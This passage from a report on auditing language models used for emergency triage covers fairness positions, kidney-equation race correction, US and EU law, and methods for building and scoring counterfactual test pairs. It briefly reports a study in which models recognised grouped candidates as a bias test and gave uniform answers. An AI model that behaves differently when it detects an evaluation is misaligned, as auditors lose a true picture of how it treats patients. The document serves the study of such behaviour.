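Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color alone will overcharge them, and can correct this only by taking race into account. Hiding a characteristic therefore doesn't guarantee fairness. Removing race from a triage note also leaves in other facts that differ by race and so partly reveal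 it, such as whether the patient arrived by ambulance.

A defender of strict invariance can reply that the model may still use the fact that a patient has no doctor to decide what to ask. It can ask about untreated illness and then respond to the answer, which is clinical information. This is a good reply when someone can answer, but it doesn't help with an unconscious patient or a system that must assign a level from a single block of text.

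### The outcome view

A patient at high risk is in danger whether the cause is genes, bad luck or injustice. If a nurse knows that people in a patient's situation often deteriorate but ignores this on principle, the patient may die in the waiting room. This is the main appeal of using every fact that improves prediction.

Nilforoshan and colleagues support this view with a proof about the common causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness. They show that a rule constrained to satisfy one of these definitions is almost always worse for everyone than some unconstrained rule. In their running example, a college wants its students to graduate and its class to be diverse. A constrained admissions rule will usually produce fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could have achieved without the constraint. Under one prominent definition, the college would have to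 admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

The proof doesn't settle the matter for triage, because it compares rules on the assumption that the decision-maker knows or can estimate how likely each applicant is to graduate. In triage, recorded outcomes partly measure the care patients received. Patients without a doctor may deteriorate more often because staff treat them late. They may also seem to deteriorate less often, because nobody tests them or because they go to a different hospital the next time. An auditor can't tell from the final figure which of these has happened.

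Supporters of the outcome view can answer that this is a reason to choose better outcomes to predict, not to ignore outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias in their models by predicting illness instead of cost. The ideal outcome would be a current illness, confirmed by a test given to every patient. In practice, doctors choose whom to test, as they did in the Indian study of suspected idiopathic intracranial hypertension.

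Under the outcome view, if prediction alone justifies raising a patient's urgency because they have no doctor, it can also justify lowering it, which the view's supporters rarely want. People without a doctor bring minor problems to the emergency department that others would take to a doctor's office, so on average they may be less ill than other patients there. If a brief note doesn't capture all of that difference, a purely predictive model will give some of them a less urgent level, and they would wait longer because they lack a doctor.

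### The causal-path view

A third approach separates the different ways in which a social fact can influence the level. For the woman with the ache, a small causal diagram has three routes, where each arrow means "affects":

- No regular doctor → untreated illness → clinical findings → urgency level
- No regular doctor → no referral letter → urgency level
- No regular doctor → urgency level

The route through untreated illness is legitimate because she has the illness now. The route through the referral letter is not legitimate, because lacking a letter doesn't make her healthier, even though staff may take a patient more seriously when a doctor has vouched for her. The direct arrow covers any response to the phrase itself, including prejudice.

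The corresponding formal definition is path-specific fairness. In the words of *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), the decision must be the one that would result if the attribute "along the unfair pathways" were different. Let Π be the set of unfair routes, and let D(Π, a′) be the level the patient would receive if A changed to a′ along those routes only. Nilforoshan and colleagues write the condition as

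E[D(Π, a′) | W] = E[D | W]

where E is an average and W is the set of facts that define which patients count as similar. If Π includes every route from A to D, and W includes all the recorded facts, the condition becomes counterfactual fairness.

To apply it to the woman, the auditor keeps her actual body, including any untreated illness, and her findings as they are. The auditor then changes "no regular doctor" to "has a regular doctor" only where it affects the referral letter and the model's direct response. If the level changes, the model has used an unfair route. The man with the blood pressure of 230/130 causes no difficulty, because his blood pressure also stays as it is. *SPARC* (2024), which proposes a method for training models to meet this kind of condition, defends the distinction on similar grounds, arguing that a ban on every effect of a sensitive attribute is too restrictive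 when the attribute influences disease.

The diagram doesn't account for untreated illnesses that have produced no findings yet, which a model can't detect directly. If the model raises the urgency level because people without doctors often have such illnesses, it is making a reasonable inference about her body, but this looks like a direct response to the phrase, just as prejudice would. A simple counterfactual pair can't separate the two. The auditor can learn more by adding the missing information to both versions, such as that a clinic checked her last week and found normal blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol. If the model was responding to the chance of untreated illness, most of the shift should disappear. If it remains, the model is responding to something else about patients without doctors.

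Critics doubt that anyone can draw the diagram correctly. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone who uses such definitions must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. In one, the woman has had a doctor since childhood and her arteries might be healthier; in another, she registered with one last month and only her paperwork differs. Whether the model's answer is fair could depend on which alternative the auditor has in mind. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) offers a partial reply, that a causal model at least makes explicit the assumptions behind people's intuitions about fairness. A panel of clinicians can then dispute a particular arrow in the diagram.

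A harder objection is that the way other people treat a patient can affect her health. A woman whose complaints doctors dismissed for years may now have advanced heart disease. A model should take that disease into account, even if neglect caused it. It should exclude only influences that don't act through her present condition, such as the tone of earlier notes or an expectation that staff will treat her slowly. Nurses already reason this way about a feverish child who has missed vaccinations.

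### The priority view

The three positions so far disagree about which facts may change the estimated risk. Under the priority view, disadvantage can justify more urgency even if the risk is the same. One argument for this view is about harm: a patient with no doctor, no car and nobody at home has fewer chances to recover from a mistaken decision, because nobody will notice if she gets worse. Another is the moral argument that helping people matters more the worse off they are, which philosophers call prioritarianism.

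Nilforoshan and colleagues include a weight of this kind in their college example. The value of admitting an applicant is the probability of graduation plus a fixed bonus, λ, for members of an underrepresented group. In triage, the simplest equivalent is to increase U, the penalty for undertriage, for disadvantaged patients. If missing an illness is 40 rather than 20 times as bad as a false alarm for a patient with no resources to fall back on, her cutoff falls from 4.8% to 1/41, or 2.4%.

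But the argument from harm is weak inside the hospital, because staff can check on a level 3 patient in the waiting room. Her lack of support becomes dangerous when she leaves, so it is a better reason for a follow-up call or a longer stay than for a higher place in the queue. Moving her up also makes other patients, some of them equally poor, wait longer. In a department where most patients are disadvantaged, most would move up, and the triage level would be a less reliable guide to who is sickest.

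A supporter could reply that discharge planning is often poor and that early attention is the only help some patients will get. That may be true of a particular hospital, but staff could give the extra attention openly, for example by rechecking such patients every half hour while they wait. They could then still read the urgency level as a measure of illness.

The argument from harm is stronger for advice given to people at home, where a model may tell someone to watch a symptom overnight. That advice is safe only if someone can notice the symptom getting worse and get help. Living alone without a phone or transport is therefore a good reason to send the user for care sooner. An auditor who scores urgency separately from place of care should expect these circumstances to affect both scores.

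### Applying the four positions to one patient

Some invented figures show how far the positions can differ. Suppose that the woman with the ache has a 3% risk of serious deterioration, judging by her findings, and that hospital records show a 5.5% rate among similar patients with no regular doctor. Suppose also that 1.5 of the extra 2.5 percentage points come from untreated illness the patients already had when they arrived, and 1 comes from slower treatment afterward.

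| Position | What "no regular doctor" may change | Risk and cut | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict invariance | Only the questions the model asks | 3%, with a cut of 4.8% | 3 |
| Outcome view | The whole recorded difference in risk | 5.5%, with a cut of 4.8% | 2 |
| Causal-path view | The part of the risk due to untreated illness | 4.5%, with a cut of 4.8% | 3 |
| Priority view | The cost of missing an illness | 3%, with a cut of 2.4% | 2 |

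If a model moves her from level 3 to level 2 when the note mentions that she has no doctor, it passes under two of these positions and fails under the other two. The auditor therefore has to choose a position and write it down before running the test.

Much of the disagreement disappears if somebody asks her about untreated illness. Suppose she says that her doctor retired a year ago and that she stopped taking her blood pressure tablets. That is direct evidence about her body, so the model may use it even under strict invariance. If it raises her risk to 6%, she belongs in level 2 under all four positions. A model that asks is therefore better than one that guesses, in either direction, from the phrase alone.

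The causal-path view fits triage best when nobody can ask follow-up questions. The urgency level is supposed to describe the patient's present condition, and under this view a model should use all the information that bears on that condition and nothing else. Applying the view requires an estimate of how much of the risk linked to a social condition acts through the patient's body, and that estimate will often be uncertain. It will therefore be hard to judge whether a small increase in urgency is correct in a borderline case.

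Downward shifts are easier to judge. Lacking a doctor does not improve anyone's health, so the causal-path view gives no reason to lower her urgency. Strict invariance rules it out, and the priority view favors raising her urgency instead. Only the outcome view could justify lowering it, and only if the records are free of the distortions Obermeyer and colleagues found. The same reasoning applies to poor housing and lack of insurance. An auditor can therefore treat a consistent downward shift for any of these facts as a fault without first deciding which view is right.

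### Race in kidney-function equations

Kidney medicine shows what can happen when a profession decides not to use a predictive fact. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In the US studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher creatinine levels on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The equation that many laboratories used from 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients.

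The multiplier could delay care. In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20 milliliters a minute, adjusted for body size. A Black patient whose result was 18 without the multiplier would have a reported result of 20.9 and would not yet qualify. Critics also objected that race is a social category and a crude substitute for whatever bodily difference affects creatinine. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race.

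Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) measured how much removing race from the equations reduced their accuracy in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The table gives each equation's median error in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
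| Old equation with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For Black participants, the new equation's error was about as large as before but in the opposite direction. For everyone else, the error grew from 0.5 to 3.9. With every equation, at least 85% of the estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value. The change therefore reduced accuracy moderately and shifted the risks between groups. An estimate that is too high can lead a doctor to miss kidney disease, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a drug or give too small a dose.

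Deleting race from the old equation would have been considerably worse for Black patients than refitting the equation without it. Adding cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does, recovered much of the accuracy lost by removing race and narrowed the difference between the groups. In triage, a direct question or test can likewise replace a social proxy.

This case is a problem for the causal-path view. The multiplier reflected a difference in people's blood, so defenders of the multiplier could say that race was acting through the body. But nobody had established what caused the difference, and the multiplier applied equally to every Black patient, regardless of muscle mass or diet. The causal-path view therefore needs to add the condition that a social fact should change the urgency level only through a bodily cause that clinicians can name and preferably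 check. Having no regular doctor may meet this condition, because high blood pressure can go untreated, but race by itself does not.

### US and EU law

In the United States, the most relevant rule is 45 CFR 92.210, a regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law. As McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains, it prohibits healthcare providers and other covered organizations from discriminating on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools." The term covers both software and paper tools such as triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*.

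Covered organizations must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of the tools they use have inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A language model that reads clinical notes would normally be among them, since the notes give the patient's age and sex. The regulation bars discrimination but does not ban every use of these characteristics, so it leaves room for triage rules based on age, such as the one for fever in newborns.

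In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the 2024 regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The rule on decision support tools is not among the provisions listed in the government's June notice of the ruling (Federal Register, 2026), which confirms that the others remain in force.

The rule covers only some of the context that an auditor might test. Housing, insurance and the lack of a regular doctor are not protected characteristics, so a shift caused by one of them would raise a legal question mainly if it disadvantaged a protected group. Section 1557 applies to health programs that receive federal money, including most hospitals, but it may not cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public.

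The European Union regulates triage systems through its AI Act, which places special duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describes two ways an emergency triage system can be high-risk. A system that is legally a medical device is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. A triage system that is not a medical device is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists emergency triage by name. One of the Commission's examples is software that prioritizes patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. The stated purpose of the classification is to ensure that such systems are accurate, safe and non-discriminatory.

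The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for medical devices. A language model that judges urgency from symptoms probably makes a clinical assessment, so it is likely to count as a medical device and have the later date. But according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's commentary, *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the non-binding draft guidelines apply the Annex III and medical device routes at once, which could make the earlier date apply. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

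The amendment also affects how an auditor may test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive personal data, such as patients' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, is not enough. Counterfactual pairs can be built from invented cases, so a provider would have to show why such pairs were inadequate before using real patients' records.

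Neither the US rule nor the EU Act sets a numerical limit on how often, or how far, the urgency level a model assigns may shift with a patient's social circumstances. A hospital in either place can be required to look for discrimination and reduce it without being told how much is acceptable.

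## Building test cases that change only the context

Counterfactual pairs are hard to write. A phrase about housing, for example, may also carry clinical information, and a model may change its answer just because the text is longer. Aljohani and colleagues dealt with many of these problems in an audit of ten open models. They added one phrase of context at a time to 352 pediatric emergency cases and recorded whether each model changed the ESI level.

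### Choosing the cases

The cases came from about 117,600 visits to one children's hospital. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) had described the selection in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*. They kept only well-documented visits, with a specific complaint, vital signs, examination findings and a medical history other than "none". They left out children who bypassed ordinary triage, which removed most level 1 patients, and children whose main problem was behavioral.

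A model has less to infer when records are complete. A phrase about housing might affect its answer more in a ten-word triage note, so the audit may underestimate how often context changes answers in practice. The selection also excluded every child with no medical history, and such children probably make up a large share of ordinary visits.

Auditors need enough borderline cases, because almost any model would look unresponsive to context if tested only on obvious emergencies and trivial complaints. Some researchers keep only cases on which physicians' advice is stable. That makes it easier to call a change in the model's advice an error, but it excludes many of the patients for whom context is most likely to change the recommended level of care.

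Running a few cases many times doesn't make up for having too few cases. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, began with six. If the context made no difference, a model's answers to each case would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and all six cases would differ in the same direction in 2 of the 64 possible patterns, or 3.1% of the time. Young and Matthews compared seven patient identities with a White man, so after correction for seven comparisons, a result had to have a probability below about 0.7% to count as significant. Six cases can't produce such a result, however often the auditor runs them, so Young and Matthews gave most weight to 50 further cases that a clinician had written.

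Real records contain the gaps and ambiguities that a deployed model will encounter. But they may already mention the fact the auditor wants to vary, and privacy rules limit which models can process them. For the bias test in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026), Lee, Shang and colleagues used a public sample of only 205 patients so that they could send the records to commercial models. Invented cases avoid both problems but are often clearer than real ones. A compromise is to rewrite real records. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) turned hospital records into 40 vignettes, added mild cases by hand because the records contained few, and had an emergency clinician and two triage nurses review them all.

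The type of case can change the result considerably. Aljohani and colleagues repeated their audit on 245 vignettes in the style of the ESI handbook. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, changed its answer in 53% of the hospital cases when a phrase about race or language was added, but in only 26% of the handbook-style ones.

### Choosing a fact and writing the phrases

The pediatric audit used 39 phrases about 18 facts, including race, insurance and crowding. Race had five versions, and every other fact had two, usually one favorable and one unfavorable, such as stable housing and homelessness.

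Aljohani and colleagues call a shift "potential bias" only when the fact gives no clinical reason to change the level. They therefore averaged their main bias results over only the demographic and socioeconomic phrases, leaving out facts such as a recent related hospital stay, which may justify a shift.

A phrase must also fit the patient. The hospital's records covered ages 0 to 21, and the audit added every phrase to every case, so it presumably described some infants as having an active substance-use disorder. A model might take this as a fact about the mother or as a sign of withdrawal in a newborn, and its response would then not show how it treats patients who use drugs.

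Clinical facts can also end up in phrases about social circumstances. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, on 220 real emergency records. With ChatGPT's help, Zhang chose 32 facts and wrote a favorable and an unfavorable description of each. Zhang then removed clinical details that ChatGPT had introduced, but some remained. The table shows two of the pairs with corrected versions.

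| Fact | Zhang's pair | Clinical information | Corrected pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | "The patient has comprehensive private insurance coverage." / "The patient is uninsured and reports delaying care due to cost concerns." | The uninsured patient may have been ill for longer | The patient has private health insurance. / The patient has no health insurance. |
| Arrival | "The patient arrived by private car after recognizing his symptoms promptly." / "The patient arrived by ambulance after experiencing delays in obtaining transportation." | One patient came early and the other came late | The patient arrived by car. / The patient arrived by ambulance. |

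A model that assigned the uninsured patient a more urgent level may therefore have responded correctly to the delay. Other descriptions have similar faults. The patient who works night shifts "reports frequent fatigue", and the patient with a regular doctor has "chronic conditions", which makes the patient in the supposedly favorable version sound less healthy.

Each corrected pair changes one fact and keeps the number of words the same. The auditor can test how a model responds to delay separately, by changing only the time since the symptoms began. The corrected ambulance phrase still has some clinical meaning, because it suggests that somebody thought the patient needed an ambulance. Giving both versions the same time of onset and findings on arrival reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

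Zhang found that the two descriptions led to different average levels for about three-quarters of the 32 facts, far more than chance would produce. The model treated ambulance arrival as a sign of severity. White patients in the hospital's data were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance at the same level of acuity, so this response could favor White patients even if the model ignored race. But the phrases also included clinical details, so it is impossible to say how much of any shift came from the social facts.

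Some facts moved the level in the same direction whether Zhang stated them favorably or unfavorably. Zhang concludes that the model reacts to certain words without understanding the sentence, but a simpler explanation is that any extra sentence would have had this effect. Zhang put each description at the start of the case, before the complaint and vital signs, and compared it only with its opposite and with no description.

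### Inserting the phrase and choosing a comparison

An auditor can add a phrase to a plain case or swap one phrase for another. If adding a phrase changes the model's answer, the cause may be the phrase's meaning or the extra text itself. Swapping keeps the length similar but measures only the difference between the two phrases' effects, so the auditor can't tell which phrase moved the answer.

Results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, show why both comparisons are useful. Compared with the plain case, stable housing lowered the urgency level in 18.2% of cases and raised it in 0.6%, while homelessness lowered it in 2.6% and raised it in 15.6%. The total rates of change, 18.8% for stable housing and 18.2% for homelessness, don't show this difference in direction.

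A case without added context is not always neutral either, because a model may assume details that the text omits. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to infer users' race from their requests for advice. When the text contained no clue, two of the models answered "White" nearly every time, though "Unknown" was an option. Adding "White" to a case may therefore give such a model no new information, while adding "Black" contradicts its assumption.

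The auditor needs a neutral sentence of about the same length in the same place to separate the effect of a phrase's meaning from the effect of extra text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, it changed 14.1%. The neutral sentence should be of similar length because larger edits cause more changes. In a test with a smaller model, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could manage at home, and rewording 60% changed 14%.

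Submitting the identical case twice measures the noise floor, which is the share of answers that change when the input doesn't. A neutral sentence is still needed to measure the effect of rewording. Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 effects of gender or writing style exceeded the models' random variation, but they could not distinguish 12 of those 14 from the effect of rewording.

Auditors need to choose a neutral sentence carefully. Yang and colleagues used "A family member came with me to the appointment", which would be a poor choice for triage because a companion can supply history and notice if the patient gets worse. If the auditor is swapping single words, one neutral word is enough. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) used "standing" in place of "White" or "Black". Across five models, "standing" changed the average score on a selection task by only −0.008, compared with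 +0.025 for "White" and +0.102 for "Black". Extra text therefore does not explain every shift, and the auditor has to check each time whether it does.

For the 58-year-old woman with the ache, a full set might look like this:

| Version | Added words | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | The answer without context |
| Neutral | "was born on a Tuesday" | The effect of extra text |
| Test phrase | "lives in a homeless shelter" | The response to the shelter, after comparison with the neutral version |
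| Opposite phrase | "lives in a rented apartment" | Whether the response depends on the kind of housing |
| Positive control | "had a heart attack last year" | Whether the model still responds to medical facts |

Averaging results over several neutral sentences is better than relying on one, since an odd sentence may have an effect of its own. Showing a model several versions at once would reveal little. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) showed five models groups of four candidates for a job, a loan or urgent care who differed only in name. The models ranked the candidates equal every time, and when asked afterward what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't show how the models would treat the same patients one at a time.

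### Results of the pediatric audit

Aljohani and colleagues added each phrase at the end of the case, under the heading "Additional Patient Context". Their prompt told the models to judge only clinical condition and expected resources, and it listed nearly all the tested facts as invalid reasons for a level. The results therefore measure how often context changed the answer despite an instruction to ignore it. A hospital that uses a different prompt could see more changes. The list included earlier hospital stays, which Aljohani and colleagues consider relevant in some cases, so a model that followed the prompt would sometimes have ignored useful information.

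The team excluded one of the ten models, MedGemma-4B-PT, because it was too unstable. It gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.72% of the cases. The table shows four of the other nine, including a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on triage cases. MedGemma-27B-IT is a medical model from Google. The any-shift rate is the share of comparisons in which the level differed from the model's answer to the plain case.

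| Model | Any shift | Downward | Upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 5.27% | 3.94% | 1.33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.02% | 11.50% | 4.53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.75% | 20.34% | 20.41% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 41.18% | 31.92% | 9.26% |

When MedGemma-27B-IT changed its answer, it moved by about two levels on average, while the fine-tuned model almost always moved by one. Larger or medically trained models were not reliably steadier. The exact overall rates are uncertain because they don't match the averages of the published rates for individual phrases, which are 6.0% for the fine-tuned model and 19.7% for its base. By either set of figures, fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of the shifts.

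The fine-tuning used 117,247 cases from the same hospital, with the levels nurses had assigned, and 245 vignettes from the ESI handbook. These cases may have taught the model to rely on complaints, vital signs and examination findings, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. The model may also have learned the nurses' mistakes.

In the repeat on handbook-style vignettes, the fine-tuned model kept its original answer in about 96% of comparisons involving demographic or socioeconomic phrases. The base model kept its answer in 84% of the demographic comparisons and 87% of the socioeconomic ones. Aljohani and colleagues present this as an external test, but the 245 vignettes are apparently the same ones they used for fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model would be as consistent on unfamiliar cases.

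The fine-tuned model responded most to a phrase about an overnight or weekend surge in patients, which changed the level in 13.35% of cases and lowered it in 10.51%. The base model lowered it in 7.10%. Aljohani and colleagues flag this as a potential concern.

The comparison with opposite phrases makes the finding less alarming. A phrase about regular weekday hours also lowered the fine-tuned model's urgency level in 6.53% of cases, so the surge accounts for a difference of about four percentage points. The surge phrase also combines time of arrival with crowding. In the audit's test of crowding alone, describing the department as quiet lowered the urgency more often (9.94%) than describing it as crowded (5.97%).

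Even stating that the patient's language was English changed 6.25% of the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 5.40% for stating that the patient needed an interpreter. Much of the model's remaining sensitivity may therefore be a response to any added line, whatever it says, but the audit did not include a neutral phrase that could confirm this.

### Names, labels and combinations

An auditor can state a patient's race and sex or suggest them with a name. Young and Matthews did both, describing "a 38-year-old Black woman" in one version of a case and giving only an age and a name such as Lakisha Washington in another. They used at least two names for each group to avoid mistaking the effect of one particular name for an effect of race.

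Explicit labels are unmistakable, but training may make models unusually careful when a prompt mentions race. Names are a more natural signal, but a model may not infer race from them. In the test by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified users as Black from 99.3% of explicit labels but from only 8.6% to 35.6% of names, depending on the list. A model that gives the same answer for every name may therefore not have inferred anyone's race. Names also suggest income and social class, as Vohra and Ravikiran point out, so a difference in answers between names is not necessarily due to race.

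The choice of signal can even reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues tested names, labels, dialect and earlier conversations in requests for health, salary and legal advice. For each model and type of advice, they noted whether most signals favored Black or White users. In 32.4% of comparisons, a single signal favored the other group. They recommend using several signals and reporting the results for each separately. A triage audit should at least include the signal that the deployed model will receive. Hospital records usually state the patient's sex, but a chatbot may receive only a name.

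Changing one fact at a time gives the results that are easiest to interpret, but it can hide responses that depend on two facts together. When Lee and colleagues varied both sex and race, GPT-4o-mini rated White women as more urgent than White men by an average of 0.29 levels, but did not rate Black women and Black men differently. A test of sex alone would have found a gap of 0.11 levels and missed this pattern.

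Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Testing all combinations of two of the 18 facts in the pediatric audit would require 714 versions of each case instead of 39. Auditors can instead choose combinations they have a specific reason to test, such as "no regular doctor" with "no known illnesses".

### Adding positive controls

A model could pass every test so far by ignoring whatever the auditor adds. To rule this out, Aljohani and colleagues added eight clinical findings to the same cases, one at a time. The table shows how often five of these findings moved the answer to a more urgent level.

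| Added finding | Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Active seizure | 85.8% | 100% |
| Blue skin and need for immediate help with breathing | 94.6% | 100% |
| New confusion | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| Severe pain that nothing relieves | 63.9% | 89.8% |
| Probable need for tests, fluids and medicine | 35.8% | 39.5% |

The fine-tuned model was therefore less affected by social context and more responsive to illness. The low figures in the last row are acceptable, because needing several resources should not raise the urgency of a child who is already at level 3 or above. However, the phrase in that row also lowered the level the fine-tuned model assigned in 5.1% of cases, which a greater need for treatment does not justify.

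These controls are mostly dramatic findings. A model that responds to a seizure may still fail to respond to a fact that matters only in a borderline case, such as a steroid inhaler in a patient with an infected bite. Auditors should add some weaker findings that, in clinicians' judgment, are just enough to move the patient across a decision threshold. If the model's answer stays the same whether the added detail is the shelter or last year's heart attack, its consistency about the shelter is no reason to trust it. The control should be about as long as the social phrase and go in the same place. Otherwise, a model that disregards the whole "Additional Patient Context" section could still pass.

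The audit needs a similar check, because a method that can't detect real differences will find no bias even when it exists. Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of known size in their triage rankings. When they planted a difference of 0.50, their analysis recovered 0.48. At 0.10 it recovered 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero, so an audit like theirs could miss a small bias.

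### Having clinicians check the pairs

Before running the test, clinicians should read each added phrase together with its case to check that it hasn't changed anything that matters for urgency. Homelessness has little bearing on how urgent a cut finger is, but in a drowsy patient on a January night it raises the possibility of hypothermia.

*MedEinst* (2026), a collection of paired diagnostic cases, provides a workable procedure. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs using seven yes-or-no questions, including whether each version was plausible and whether the edits were as small as possible. They passed 96.1% of the pairs, and the researchers revised or removed the rest. The physicians' agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). These pairs deliberately contained clinical differences that changed the diagnosis, so reviewers of a triage audit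 would instead have to confirm that both versions call for the same triage level.

Reviewers may not agree on whether a change in context should change the answer. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, asked reviewers whether the ideal answers to two versions of a question should differ. Health equity specialists said yes more often than physicians did, and agreement within each group was modest at best. Some of this disagreement may concern values as well as medicine, because two reviewers will expect different answers if only one of them counts the lack of a doctor as evidence of untreated illness. The auditor can use the pairs that reviewers agree on for the main test and report the disputed ones separately.

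The underlying cases need checking too. The pediatric audit used short summaries that a language model had written from triage notes. Aljohani and colleagues report that in the team's earlier work, an emergency physician compared 50 such summaries with the original notes and judged 90% of them faithful, with most of the errors being omissions. An omitted finding is absent from both versions of a case, so it can't by itself create a shift between them, but it can make a clear case look borderline and more sensitive to context than the real patient's case would be.

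Reviewers who see both versions side by side know what the auditor is testing, so it helps to have a second group assign levels to single versions, as in the experiment with filmed triage cases. If this group's levels also differ between versions, either the phrase carries clinical information or the clinicians share the bias that the audit is meant to detect. The auditor will have to ask the clinicians for their reasons to find out which.

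## Measuring shifts in assigned urgency

After clinicians approve the pairs and the auditor runs them, each case has two urgency levels to compare. No single number summarizes these comparisons well. A measure may ignore the direction of the shifts or let opposite shifts cancel out, and it will usually include some changes that would have happened even if the auditor had submitted the same text twice.

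### From one pair to a thousand

For a single pair, the change in level is

Δ = level with the added context − level without it.

Level 1 is the most urgent, so a positive Δ is a downward shift in urgency. If the model moves the woman with the ache from level 2 to level 3 when the note mentions the shelter, Δ is +1.

Suppose an auditor adds the shelter phrase to 1,000 cases and 100 answers change. Sixty shift to lower urgency: 30 from level 2 to 3, 20 from level 3 to 4, and 10 from level 2 to 4. Forty shift to higher urgency: 15 from level 3 to 2, and 25 from level 4 to 3. The table shows the common measures for these results, where N is the number of pairs.

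| Measure | Formula | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Pairs with Δ ≠ 0, divided by N | 10% | Direction and size |
| Downward rate | Pairs with Δ > 0, divided by N | 6% | Size, and any upward shifts |
| Upward rate | Pairs with Δ < 0, divided by N | 4% | Size, and any downward shifts |
| Net shift | Sum of Δ, divided by N | +0.03 levels | Opposite shifts that cancel out |
| Mean absolute shift | Sum of Δ without its sign, divided by N | 0.11 levels | Direction, and whether shifts are many and small or few and large |
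| Shifts of more than one level | Pairs with Δ of 2 or more in either direction, divided by N | 1% | Every one-level shift, even from level 2 to 3 |
| Crossings between levels 2 and 3 | Pairs with one answer at level 1 or 2 and the other at 3, 4 or 5, divided by N | 5.5% (4% down, 1.5% up) | Shifts elsewhere, such as from level 1 to 2 |

Shifts between different pairs of levels deserve separate attention because the levels are not evenly spaced. A patient who drops from level 2 to level 3 is no longer classed as unable to wait safely. A drop from level 3 to level 4 may mainly reflect the tests and treatments the patient is expected to need, as *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) points out. In the invented set, downward shifts outnumber upward ones by 60 to 40 overall, but by 40 to 15 between levels 2 and 3, the most important border.

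The same word can refer to different measures in published figures. In the pediatric audit, Aljohani and colleagues call a shift "significant" if it exceeds one level, as it does in 10 of these 1,000 pairs. In their earlier paper on fine-tuning, "significant" undertriage meant assigning level 3, 4 or 5 to a patient whom a nurse had put in level 2. The nearest equivalent in these pairs is the 40 downward crossings.

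All these measures miss changes in a model's probabilities that leave its answer the same. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Making the subject female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%, but the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with rewording. An auditor can detect such effects by reading the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide, or by running each version many times.

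### Shifts that cancel out

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 cases to a model twice, once describing the patient as a man and once as a woman. The model assigns urgency level 2 to 500 of the men and level 3 to the other 500. When the same patients are described as women, 200 cases move from level 2 to level 3 and another 200 move from level 3 to level 2. Both sexes are still split evenly between the two levels, with an average of 2.5, but 400 of the 1,000 patients would get a different level if their sex were different.

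When both groups contain the same cases, the difference in the share assigned level 1 or 2 is

(downward crossings − upward crossings) / N.

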